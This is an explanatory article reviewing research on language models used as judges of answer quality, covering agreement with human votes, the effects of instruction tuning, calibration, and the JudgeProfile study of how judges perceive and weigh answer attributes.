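Instead of using likelihood scores, one can ask a chat model which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it against several thousand human votes. They expected it to work because developers often train chat models with RLHF, so the models "already exhibit strong human alignment". But they did not test an untuned judge, so their results cannot show whether tuning explains how well the models' verdicts matched the votes. Later experiments compared the same models before and after tuning, and their results depend heavily on how one asks for the verdict.

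### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. Six models answered them, from LLaMA-13B, an untuned base model, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if GPT-4 picked the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

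| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| First answers, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up answers, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up answers, ties counted | 66% | 67% |

GPT-4's four-point lead in the first row does not make it a better judge than a person, because a judge can beat the human baseline just by siding with the majority, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If every pair split the voters in the same proportion, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would score 89%. Zheng and colleagues give a similar upper limit of 90%, which is how often a voter agreed with the majority of recorded votes. That figure adds little evidence, because two votes per pair would produce it automatically, with voters agreeing on 81% of pairs and each counting as half right on the other 19%, for a total of 90.5%. GPT-4's 85%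 was therefore good, but probably a few points below the best possible score.

The two columns also cover different pairs. Leaving out ties removes every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, and these are likely to be the close ones. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of votes from Chatbot Arena, Claude-v1 with 84% and GPT-3.5 with 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The two weaker judges looked nearly as good as GPT-4 when ties were left out only because they gave a firm verdict less often.

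Many of the MT-Bench pairs were also easy. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for systems of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a later model, GPT-4.1, judged each pair only once, with the answers in random order, and called a tie on just 4.25% of single-turn queries. When neither GPT-4.1 nor the users called a tie, it picked the users' winner 2,298 times and their loser 1,102 times, an agreement rate of 68%. The systems were probably closer in quality by then, and judging each pair again in the opposite order would have turned some of the wrong verdicts into ties.

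When a person disagreed with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may have made a mistaken choice sound convincing. GPT-4 also misjudged answers to problems it could solve itself. In one example, it solved an arithmetic problem correctly when asked directly, but accepted a wrong total when judging two answers to the same problem. On a small test of ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. It did so only three times when it first wrote its own solution and was then given that solution as a reference.

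### Base models and their tuned versions

Zheng and colleagues' chat model, Vicuna-13B, gives an early hint that instruction tuning can greatly improve a model's writing without making it a usable judge. They made it by training LLaMA-13B on conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers an average of 6.39 out of 10, compared with 2.61 for LLaMA's. But when Vicuna was the judge, its verdict stayed the same on at most 16% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Between 23% and 79% of its replies, depending on the prompt, were not in a form that a program could read.

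In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared base models directly with their tuned versions. They mainly studied how far written criteria can predict the reception of creative work, and made this comparison to test whether post-training affected their judges' scores. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all scored texts on 24 criteria for each of three tasks: predicting which papers a conference accepted, which public comments on proposed US regulations received a response, and which short stories readers voted up.

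Spangher and colleagues first tested whether each judge could tell real text from nonsense. Each batch included 30 real texts and 30 made by shuffling the words of two others. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scrambled one. Guessing would give 0.5, and they required 0.8. They then used a separate fitted model to combine the 24 scores and measured, also by AUC, how well the result predicted the human decisions. These are the results for Gemma.

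| Task | Real above scrambled: base | Tuned | Predicting the decision: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Comments answered | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stories voted up | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The base model failed the nonsense test on all three tasks, and the tuned model passed it on all three. The Llama results were harder to interpret because the scores were so crude. When Llama wrote its scores out, the base version used only 0 and 10, and the tuned version gave the same score to between 67% and 95% of texts, depending on the task. Both versions passed or nearly passed the nonsense test, but it is hard to learn much about finer differences from their scores.

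Poor instructions do not seem to explain the base models' failure. Spangher and colleagues had another language model rewrite the criteria separately for each judge, without seeing any of the human decisions. This raised the base Gemma's AUC by at most 0.01 and the base Llama's by at most 0.04. When each judge used its own best instructions, the tuned Gemma still beat its base version by 0.06 to 0.10. The tuned Llama beat its base version by 0.05 or 0.06 on papers and comments, and was level with it on stories.

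Spangher and colleagues conclude that a base model of this size cannot judge by a rubric. If so, tuning produced at least some of the gains in the table by teaching the model to apply a criterion and report a score. It may also have taught the model something about what reviewers, officials or readers like, but the taste of the base and tuned versions can't be compared if the base model isn't really judging. Spangher and colleagues therefore don't attribute any of the differences to an effect of tuning on taste.

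### A question that a base model can complete

Base models do better when the question looks like ordinary text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, showed models a writing prompt and two very short stories, labelled A and B, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities of A and B as the next token, then repeated the test with the stories swapped and averaged the results. A base model only has to continue the document, so it doesn't need to understand instructions.

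The study tested two families of models, each with about seven billion parameters, at several stages of training. OLMo-2 has a base version, versions after instruction tuning and DPO, and a final version with added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral-7B and has instruction-tuned and DPO versions. Each version compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often it preferred the real story.

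| Judge | Asked which is "better" | Asked which is "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 instruction-tuned | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr instruction-tuned | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% |

Both base models passed with either word, so the claim that tuning creates the ability to judge needs qualifying. These base models could make a simple comparison if the answer was a natural next word, but the Gemma base model failed when it had to score one text at a time against a written criterion. Format is the most obvious difference between the two experiments, but it may not fully explain the results, because the models and texts also differed.

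The test is easy, though. When the alternative was a good story written for a different prompt, the judges chose the right story only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was better. Neither the base nor the tuned models reliably detected that a story did not answer its prompt.

The tuned models failed when asked which story was "more creative". Most tended to answer A whatever the order, but the instruction-tuned Zephyr picked the scrambled story 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Changing the word helped, but putting the question in the format the model had seen during instruction tuning did not. The researchers' code had produced the phrase "more better", but the two instruction-tuned models also passed when the researchers corrected the grammar. The judges' choices between two real stories were less erratic, so the failure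 may matter less in practice than the table suggests.

The experiment mainly tested whether a model's preferences as a judge follow its habits as a writer. Tuning made the models' stories easier for an outside model to predict, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. If judging followed writing, the tuned judges should also have developed a stronger preference for predictable stories. But when the models were asked which of two stories was better, no tuned judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point on the average pair. The uncertainty allows growth of about five points on pairs with the largest differences in predictability. Tuning therefore had little if any effect on the models' preference for predictable writing.

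Tuning did change the effects of story length and order. When asked which of two equally predictable stories was better, the base Zephyr favored one twice as long as the other by about 5 points, and the DPO version favored it by 12. In OLMo-2, the longer story's disadvantage on the same question grew from about 5 points to 11. When the question was which story was more creative, tuning shifted both families toward longer stories. Swapping the order of the stories changed the judges' probabilities by an average of 15 points in both base models, 37 in the tuned OLMo-2 and 21 in the tuned Zephyr. Nobody had rated these stories, so it is unknown whether tuning brought the judges closer to people's choices or moved them further away.

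### How much a base model already knows

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that base models already have most of the ability to evaluate answers and that training only brings it out. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few worked examples in the prompt and asked it to answer a question, then predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answer. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured the match with

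match = (1 − average error / 9)²

where the average error is the mean gap between the predicted and actual scores on the five qualities. They call this calibration, but it is different from the usual meaning of the word, which comes up below. A perfect prediction gives 1. On questions from HelpSteer2, a human-annotated dataset, the base model's match was 0.632, which corresponds to an average error of roughly 1.8 points.

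Zhang and colleagues then trained the model by alternating between two phases. In one, they used reinforcement learning to reward good answers and accurate score predictions. In the other, they took answers the model had just written, replaced its predicted scores with GPT-5.4's actual scores, and trained it only on those scores. After 15 cycles with only 160 different examples, the match on HelpSteer2 rose to 0.731, with an average error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000 examples. The same alternating method raised Llama-3-8B's match from 0.501 to 0.749.

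A model that already had the ability would be expected to need this little data. But the starting score is weaker evidence of that ability than it looks, because it is compared with random guessing. If a judge's scores are typically 1.5 points away from 7, a model that wrote 7 every time would get a match of 0.69 regardless of the input. The untrained Qwen model was worst at predicting very high and very low scores, as a model that mostly guessed near the middle would be. Part of what a model can learn from 160 examples is how generously GPT-5.4 scores.

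Two results suggest that the model learned more than that. After training, it predicted high and low scores about as well as middling ones, which a constant guess could not do. Its predictions also moved closer to the scores of two judges not used in training, from 0.585 to 0.670 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.651 to 0.709 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But all three judges are language models, and they may share preferences that people do not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement between models, not agreement with human preferences, and ran each condition only once.

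These results are compatible with Spangher and colleagues' finding if a base model encodes some information about quality but cannot give a verdict when asked. Worked examples and an unfinished sentence both make the form of the answer obvious, and instruction tuning makes them less necessary. On this view, tuning turns a model into a judge partly by teaching it what kind of reply the question calls for. Neither experiment shows, for human preferences, how much tuning adds to the information about quality that the model already has.

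### Whether better writers are better judges

If learning to write well also taught models to judge, the best writers should be the best judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) tested this on 15 tuned models, with GPT-4o as the standard for both abilities. Each model answered 805 questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 500 harder, more technical ones from Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the paper ranked the models as writers by their share of wins. The models then judged the same pairs of answers, and the paper ranked them as judges by their kappa with GPT-4o's verdicts.

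| Spearman correlation between the two rankings | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only pairs on which GPT-4o was consistent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| All pairs | 0.74 | 0.79 |

With 15 models, a model's two ranks typically differ by about one place at a correlation of 0.97 and by nearly three at 0.79. The higher figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard pairs.

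Removing them makes sense because a judge with the same position bias as GPT-4o would be scored as correct on pairs where GPT-4o simply picked whichever answer came first. But the remaining pairs are those that GPT-4o judged to be clearly different, so the 0.97 is best read as a result about clear cases. A judge in real use also has to handle the other pairs.

Using a model as the standard causes a more basic problem, because a model that resembles GPT-4o will both write what GPT-4o likes and judge as GPT-4o does. It will therefore rank higher at both writing and judging, even if people disagree with both models. Liu and colleagues found signs of favouritism when they turned their method into AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge. They made one version with GPT-4o's verdicts and another with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The GPT-4o version ranked an earlier GPT-4o second,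 and the Claude version ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. With weaker models as the standard, the correlation between writing and judging was generally lower.

They also had 23 models judge 4,188 comparisons from HelpSteer3 in which the human annotators clearly preferred one answer. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people most, scoring 73.1, followed by an early GPT-4o with 71.3. Gemma 2 2B scored 16.1 and Llama 3 8B 23.5. These scores appear to be kappas multiplied by 100. If people chose the first and second answers equally often, 73.1 would mean about 87% agreement and 16.1 about 58%. So instruction tuning does not guarantee good judgement, even when people clearly prefer one answer.

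The models' ranking as judges of the HelpSteer3 pairs had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking as writers on Chatbot Arena, for which Liu and colleagues used the version that corrects for style. This is the best evidence here that models that judge well also write well, because people supplied the standard for both. AlignEval's correlation with the Arena ranking was slightly higher, at 0.86 when it used GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.89 when it used Claude's.

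But a high correlation is easy to get across such a range of models, because large, recent models do better than small, old ones at nearly everything. IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a model has followed instructions such as those on formatting, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena ranking, although it involves no judging. Among the ten models in the comparison with the highest Arena places, the correlation between judging the HelpSteer3 pairs and the Arena ranking works out at only about 0.2. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest Arena place of those ten but was the third-best judge. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but which of two strong models writes better is evidently a poor guide to which judges better.

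All 15 models in the main experiment had been through post-training, so Liu and colleagues could not say whether post-training improved either ability. Their results would look the same if both abilities came mostly from larger and better base models. Comparing one model with itself before and after tuning is a more direct test, although the base version may not be able to judge on request.

### Predicting what people do

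Another way to test how tuning affects a model's grasp of people avoids that problem. Researchers give the model a record of what a person saw and measure the probability it assigns to what that person did next, rather than asking it for a verdict. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one of these experiments, people see letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is an English word.

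The researchers compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every pairing, the base model gave the participants' real responses a higher probability. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small, but they appeared in every area of psychology covered and were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

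The gap grew with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so the growth did not come from weaker starting points. However, Alibaba has not released the largest base models in its latest generations, so differences in size may account for some of the trend.

Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable responses matched people's responses less often after tuning. Greater certainty alone would have left the most probable response the same, so tuning had also changed which response that was. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites some of the shortcuts and errors that base models had picked up from human writing. Overconfidence could also explain part of why tuned models predict people less well, because people are inconsistent, and a model that puts 99%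 on one response does badly whenever someone gives another.

Post-training can also make a model more like people, depending on what the training rewards. Centaur, which researchers trained further on people's responses in an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, predicted people's behaviour better on experiments that were not in its training data, with an average d of 0.28. Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, hardly improved its predictions of what that person would do.

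Psych-201 measures behaviour in experiments, not judgements of text. A person who makes a mistake in a reasoning puzzle may still prefer the correct solution when shown both answers, and a model that has learned to give correct solutions may predict that preference well. The study does not show that tuned models are worse than base models at choosing the answer a reader would prefer, but it is evidence against the general idea that tuning on human preferences makes a model more human-like in every task.

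### Confidence after tuning

Tuning can also leave a judge about as accurate as before but make its confidence a worse guide to when it is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews research showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they make the answers more accurate. OpenAI documented this effect in its technical report on GPT-4.

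That result concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. A tuned model can also state its confidence in words, and for some models this stated confidence is better calibrated than the probabilities. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, so a model grading its own work may rate it too highly.

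Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a badly calibrated judge will produce biased rankings, but whether it does depends on how researchers use its verdicts. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones, but reports 95% confidence on all of them. If researchers only count which answer it picked, the inflated confidence changes nothing. If they weight each verdict by its confidence, the hard pairs count for far too much. If they have people check only the pairs where the judge reports less than 80% confidence, no pairs will be checked, including the hard ones.

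Nik Khah and Bahreini's story judges show how this could arise. When asked which story was more creative, the tuned judges gave more spread-out probabilities for real pairs than the base models did, which usually means firmer choices. But the tuned judges could no longer reliably tell a story from its own scrambled words. The researchers did not compare the probabilities with human choices, so these results don't measure calibration.

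Such a measurement would not be difficult. It needs a confidence figure and a record of whether the verdict was right. Any set of human votes on pairs of answers can supply that record, if we accept the voters' choice as the standard. Developers rarely publish such measurements, even for ordinary questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

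## What judges notice and what they weigh: 21 models on 50,000 pairs

Two tuned models can give clear, readable verdicts and still pick different answers. One may have missed something, such as a factual error, or both may have noticed the same things and weighed them differently. A judge that misses errors needs to get better at detecting them, but one that weighs things unusually may only need a new rule for combining what it already notices.

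In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues, from Meta and three universities, tried to tell these cases apart. They use *perception* for how a judge compares two answers on individual qualities, and *prioritisation* for how much each quality counts towards the final choice.

### 87 questions about each pair

The study uses 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Nine of the sources record people's choices, including votes from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Two record choices made by language models, and six are benchmarks with their own answer keys. The 21 judges range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and come from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Muse and Kimi families. The study did not include any Claude, GPT or Gemini models. It also did not test any model both before and after tuning, so it describes the judges' priorities but does not show which stage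 of training produced them.

Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and answered 87 questions about which answer had more of some quality, such as clarity, humour, verbosity or factual accuracy. More of a quality isn't always better, since an answer can be too long or too cautious. The researchers put each question in a separate prompt and asked it twice, swapping the order of the two answers, which took 182.7 million calls to the models. They counted a reply only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

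Separate prompts help limit halo effects, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its ratings of the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one prompt per criterion in its main runs for the same reason. But a judge's general impression of an answer may still influence its reply to every prompt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes this risk in people, who may decide that a response is bad and then report more errors in it.

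### Different winners, similar observations

Two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this pattern "hidden consensus". Both figures leave out the two smallest Qwen models, which picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Including them lowers the first figure to 83.6%.

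One pair answers the question "What's the best home workout routine?" Answer A says it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. Answer B lists six exercises, such as squats and chin-ups, and mentions some cardio. Eight of the 19 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply about insight found A more insightful. The judges seem to have disagreed about whether a user asking this question needs a list of exercises or a warning to seek professional advice.

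However, the 85.9% agreement covers only a small part of the data. When two judges chose different winners, both gave consistent replies on about 19 of the 87 attributes (22%). Agreement fell to 69.5% when the researchers used only the first reply to each question.

The filter can raise agreement substantially even when judges differ only through random error. Suppose every judge correctly picks which of two answers has more of a quality 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent each time it is asked. Asked once, two judges agree 68% of the time. If a judge gives the same reply twice, that reply is right with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, so two judges that both pass the filter agree 89% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones, so the real judges may well perceive much the same things, with a good deal of random error.

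But the researchers asked for each overall verdict in only one order and didn't filter the verdicts. Some of the disagreements about winners might have disappeared if they had asked in both orders. On a matched set of pairs with a single reply to every question, the judges agreed on 76.7% of winners and 76.5% of attributes. The study shows that judges with opposite verdicts usually agree about the differences that both report consistently, but it doesn't establish that judges agree more about attributes than about winners.

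The 87 attributes also overlap. Verbosity, elaboration, detail, depth and breadth are separate questions, but a much longer answer will often have more of all five, so agreement on them may largely be agreement about which answer is longer. Agreement was much lower on some qualities that matter more, as these figures for all 21 judges show.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
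|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges agree about verbosity almost equally often whether or not they chose the same winner, but for the last three rows the difference is 23 to 26 points. Judges may choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is correct. Alternatively, a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also call it more accurate, which would be a halo effect. Either way, different priorities alone do not explain the disagreement. Harmfulness is an exception among the qualities that strongly predict verdicts, since judges agreed about it whichever winner they chose.

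### Seven people and 23 pairs

Seven people also judged 23 of the pairs, 21 chosen because the models had disagreed about them and two as controls. For each pair, they picked a winner and then compared the answers on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, the raters agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

This shows that people can also see the same differences yet choose different winners. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers chose cases in which the differences were easy to inspect and asked about only a few attributes in each. On the two controls, by contrast, all seven raters chose the same winner but agreed on only 84.7% of the attribute comparisons.

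When asked about attributes, most raters and most models named the same answer in 54 of 55 comparisons. The exception concerned a list of an academic's hobbies that ended with alcohol. Fifteen of the 21 models consistently found it funnier than the other answer, and none found it less funny, while the raters split three to three. On the overall winner, the majorities matched in only 11 of the 20 disputed cases where the raters had a majority. That is about what chance would give, but the models were nearly evenly split on many of these pairs, so their majority means little.

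In one case, a user wrote that all their lamps had been stolen in the night, and that they might have looked glum, "but how do you think I felt?" Answer A joked that they must have been "de-lighted". Answer B offered sympathy and suggested going to the police. All seven raters found A funnier and B more empathetic, and 19 of the 21 models consistently judged them the same way. But the models preferred the joke by 13 to 8, while the raters preferred the sympathy by four to two, with one abstention. The pair came from Chatbot Arena, where the original voter had also chosen the joke and may have intended the message as the set-up for a pun.

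The raters agreed more about a greeting addressed to Obi-Wan Kenobi, a character from *Star Wars*. One answer was in character, and the other explained that it came from an AI. Twelve of the 21 models preferred the explanation, but all six raters who made a choice preferred the role-play. Both groups found the role-play more creative.

### Recovering a judge's weights

To estimate a judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted its overall verdicts from its attribute replies with a logistic model:

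P(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge picked answer A as having more of the attribute, −1 if it picked B, and 0 if it gave no consistent reply. Each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a general leaning towards A or B, and σ is the logistic function. Having more of an attribute makes an answer more likely to be preferred if the weight is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

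In an invented example based on the workout question, both judges say that B is more specific and that A is more insightful and more cautious, and b is 0.

| Attribute | d | First judge's weight | Second judge's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Insight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Caution | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total (sum of weight × d) | | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of picking A | | 43% | 60% |

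The first judge will probably pick B and the second A, although they gave the same reply about every attribute.

For the real judges, the model correctly predicted about 82% of verdicts on pairs it had not been fitted to. The weights differed between judges, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.61. Estimation error explains little of this, because the correlation was 0.94 in simulations where all the judges had the same true weights. The differences also remained when the researchers replaced each judge's attribute replies with the majority's and fitted only the weights to that judge's verdicts.

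With these shared replies, all 19 judges gave positive weights to correctness and strategy quality, but they differed in which qualities they weighted most. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. The two models are from successive generations of one family, so a developer who replaces a judge with its successor may get different weights as well as different accuracy.

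Cao and colleagues also looked for pairs on which two judges gave consistent replies about at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed about at least one shared attribute. The rate fell from 14.5% to 7.5% when the judges had to agree on at least 40 attributes, though this also changed which pairs were included. The remaining disagreement could come from different priorities, noise, or a quality that no question covered. The size of a difference could also matter, because the model treats a slightly longer answer the same as one ten times longer.

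Another test suggests that perception matters a good deal. Replacing each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered the accuracy of the predicted verdicts from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the attribute replies instead lowered it to 73.9%. The researchers warn against comparing the two drops directly, since one swap changes 87 numbers and the other changes the replies for every pair. Even so, the result does not support the idea that judges differ mainly in their priorities.

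The weights summarise a judge's behaviour, but the model may reach its verdicts in a quite different way. For instance, detail may affect its verdicts only when both answers are correct, which a fixed weight for detail can't express. Kitch and Shah (2026) prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* that if an evaluator's real rule is not a weighted sum, a fitted weighted sum can predict scores about as badly as random guessing. They also show that the fitted sum can reverse which of two criteria appears more important when some combinations of ratings are much more common than others.

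Their alternative assumes only that a higher rating on any criterion never lowers the overall score. They used it to compare how people and models combine ratings of a scientific paper's qualities into an overall score, and found that GPT-4o's rule was closer to the human reviewers' rule than Llama 3.1 70B's was. The assumption would not suit qualities such as length or caution, where more can be worse.

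### Refitting the weights

If a judge notices the right things but weighs them differently from people, one can change the weights without changing the language model or its attribute replies. Cao and colleagues call this *reweighting*. They fit the same logistic model to a dataset's labels instead of the judge's own verdicts. In the invented example, suppose people usually prefer the more specific answer. Fitting to their choices might raise the second judge's weight on specificity from 0.5 to 1.0. Its total would then fall from 0.4 to −0.1, changing the predicted verdict from A to B.

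The researchers fitted separate weights for each judge and source on three-quarters of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The gains varied greatly between sources.

| Source | Who or what supplied the labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Benchmark | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench votes | People | 62.1% | 78.5% |
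| Nectar | Language model | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| SHP | People | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, general votes | People | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The RM-Bench gain is weak evidence about priorities in general, because the researchers used only pairs in which the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was elaborately formatted. The longer answer was preferred in 3.8% of these pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score about 96%. Excluding RM-Bench lowers the average gain from 5.5 points to 4.0 across the remaining 16 sources.

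The average gain across the nine sources with human labels is 4.7 points, or 3.2 without MT-Bench. The MT-Bench gain may be inflated too. Its pairs come from only 80 questions and six models, so the training and test pairs must share many questions, and the weights may be tuned to the style of the stronger models.

Part of the remaining gain may be unrelated to priorities. The unchanged judge was given each pair once, in one order, while reweighting uses 174 calls per pair, two for each attribute. The researchers also counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, whereas the logistic model always gives a readable one. Qwen3.5-4B agreed with people on 33.7% of summary pairs before reweighting, well below chance, and on 61.1% afterwards. Some of that rise probably came from fixing a broken output format or a strong position bias.

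Reweighting can also throw away information. Kimi K3, the strongest judge overall, fell from 93.5% to 80.5% on JudgeBench, which includes many questions with a correct answer. When a judge has identified the correct answer, its direct verdict can reflect that, but the weighted sum mixes correctness with dozens of other qualities. JudgeBench also had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so some of the fitted weights were probably noise.

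### Fine-tuning and rubrics

Developers more often adapt a judge by training it further or by giving it a rubric, a written list of criteria. Cao and colleagues compared both approaches with reweighting on four judges. They fine-tuned the judges with LoRA. For the rubric, they listed in the prompt the six attributes with the largest fitted weights for each judge and source. The table shows agreement with the labels on 11,765 test pairs.

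| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
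| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting with six attributes | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |

With 256 labels per source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. On three judges, reweighting with just 32 labels per source beat fine-tuning with 256. A label records only which answer won, so it is hard to determine from a few hundred examples what fine-tuning should change in the model, while reweighting has only 87 weights to set. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges. Unlike reweighting, it can change which qualities a model detects and how the model combines them. But the researchers ran each fine-tuning experiment only once, and other settings might have given better results with few labels.

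Reweighting did 0.6 to 1.4 points worse with six attributes than with 87. *What's In My Human Feedback?* found something similar using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation of text into features that people can often interpret. A small number of these features accounted for much of the preference in seven feedback datasets.

The rubric improved all four judges, but reweighting with the same six attributes did better on three of them and equally well on the fourth. A rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to resolve conflicts between them. With the rubric in its prompt, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with the labels more often, yet the weights fitted to its new verdicts were less like those fitted to the labels. For all four judges, the original replies to the attribute questions also predicted the new verdicts less well. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed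 the attributes, or led them to combine the attributes in a way that a weighted sum does not capture. The researchers did not ask the attribute questions again with the rubric in the prompt, which would be necessary to find out.

Clearer wording does not necessarily help either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges apply rubrics in three areas and identified the clauses the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.58, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change. In the other two areas, medical conversations and dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The judges may have had different priorities from the experts, which clearer definitions of the criteria would not have changed. They may also have come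 to share a reading of the clauses that the experts did not.

### Which people's weights

Fitting weights to people's choices can also copy priorities that a developer might not want. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* modelled people's overall scores using ten kinds of error in the answers. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. A judge adapted to such scores could become better at predicting them while giving less weight to accuracy.

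The sources in JudgeProfile also differ in what they reward. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the labels 79% of the time in Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. A judge reweighted for one would do badly on the other.

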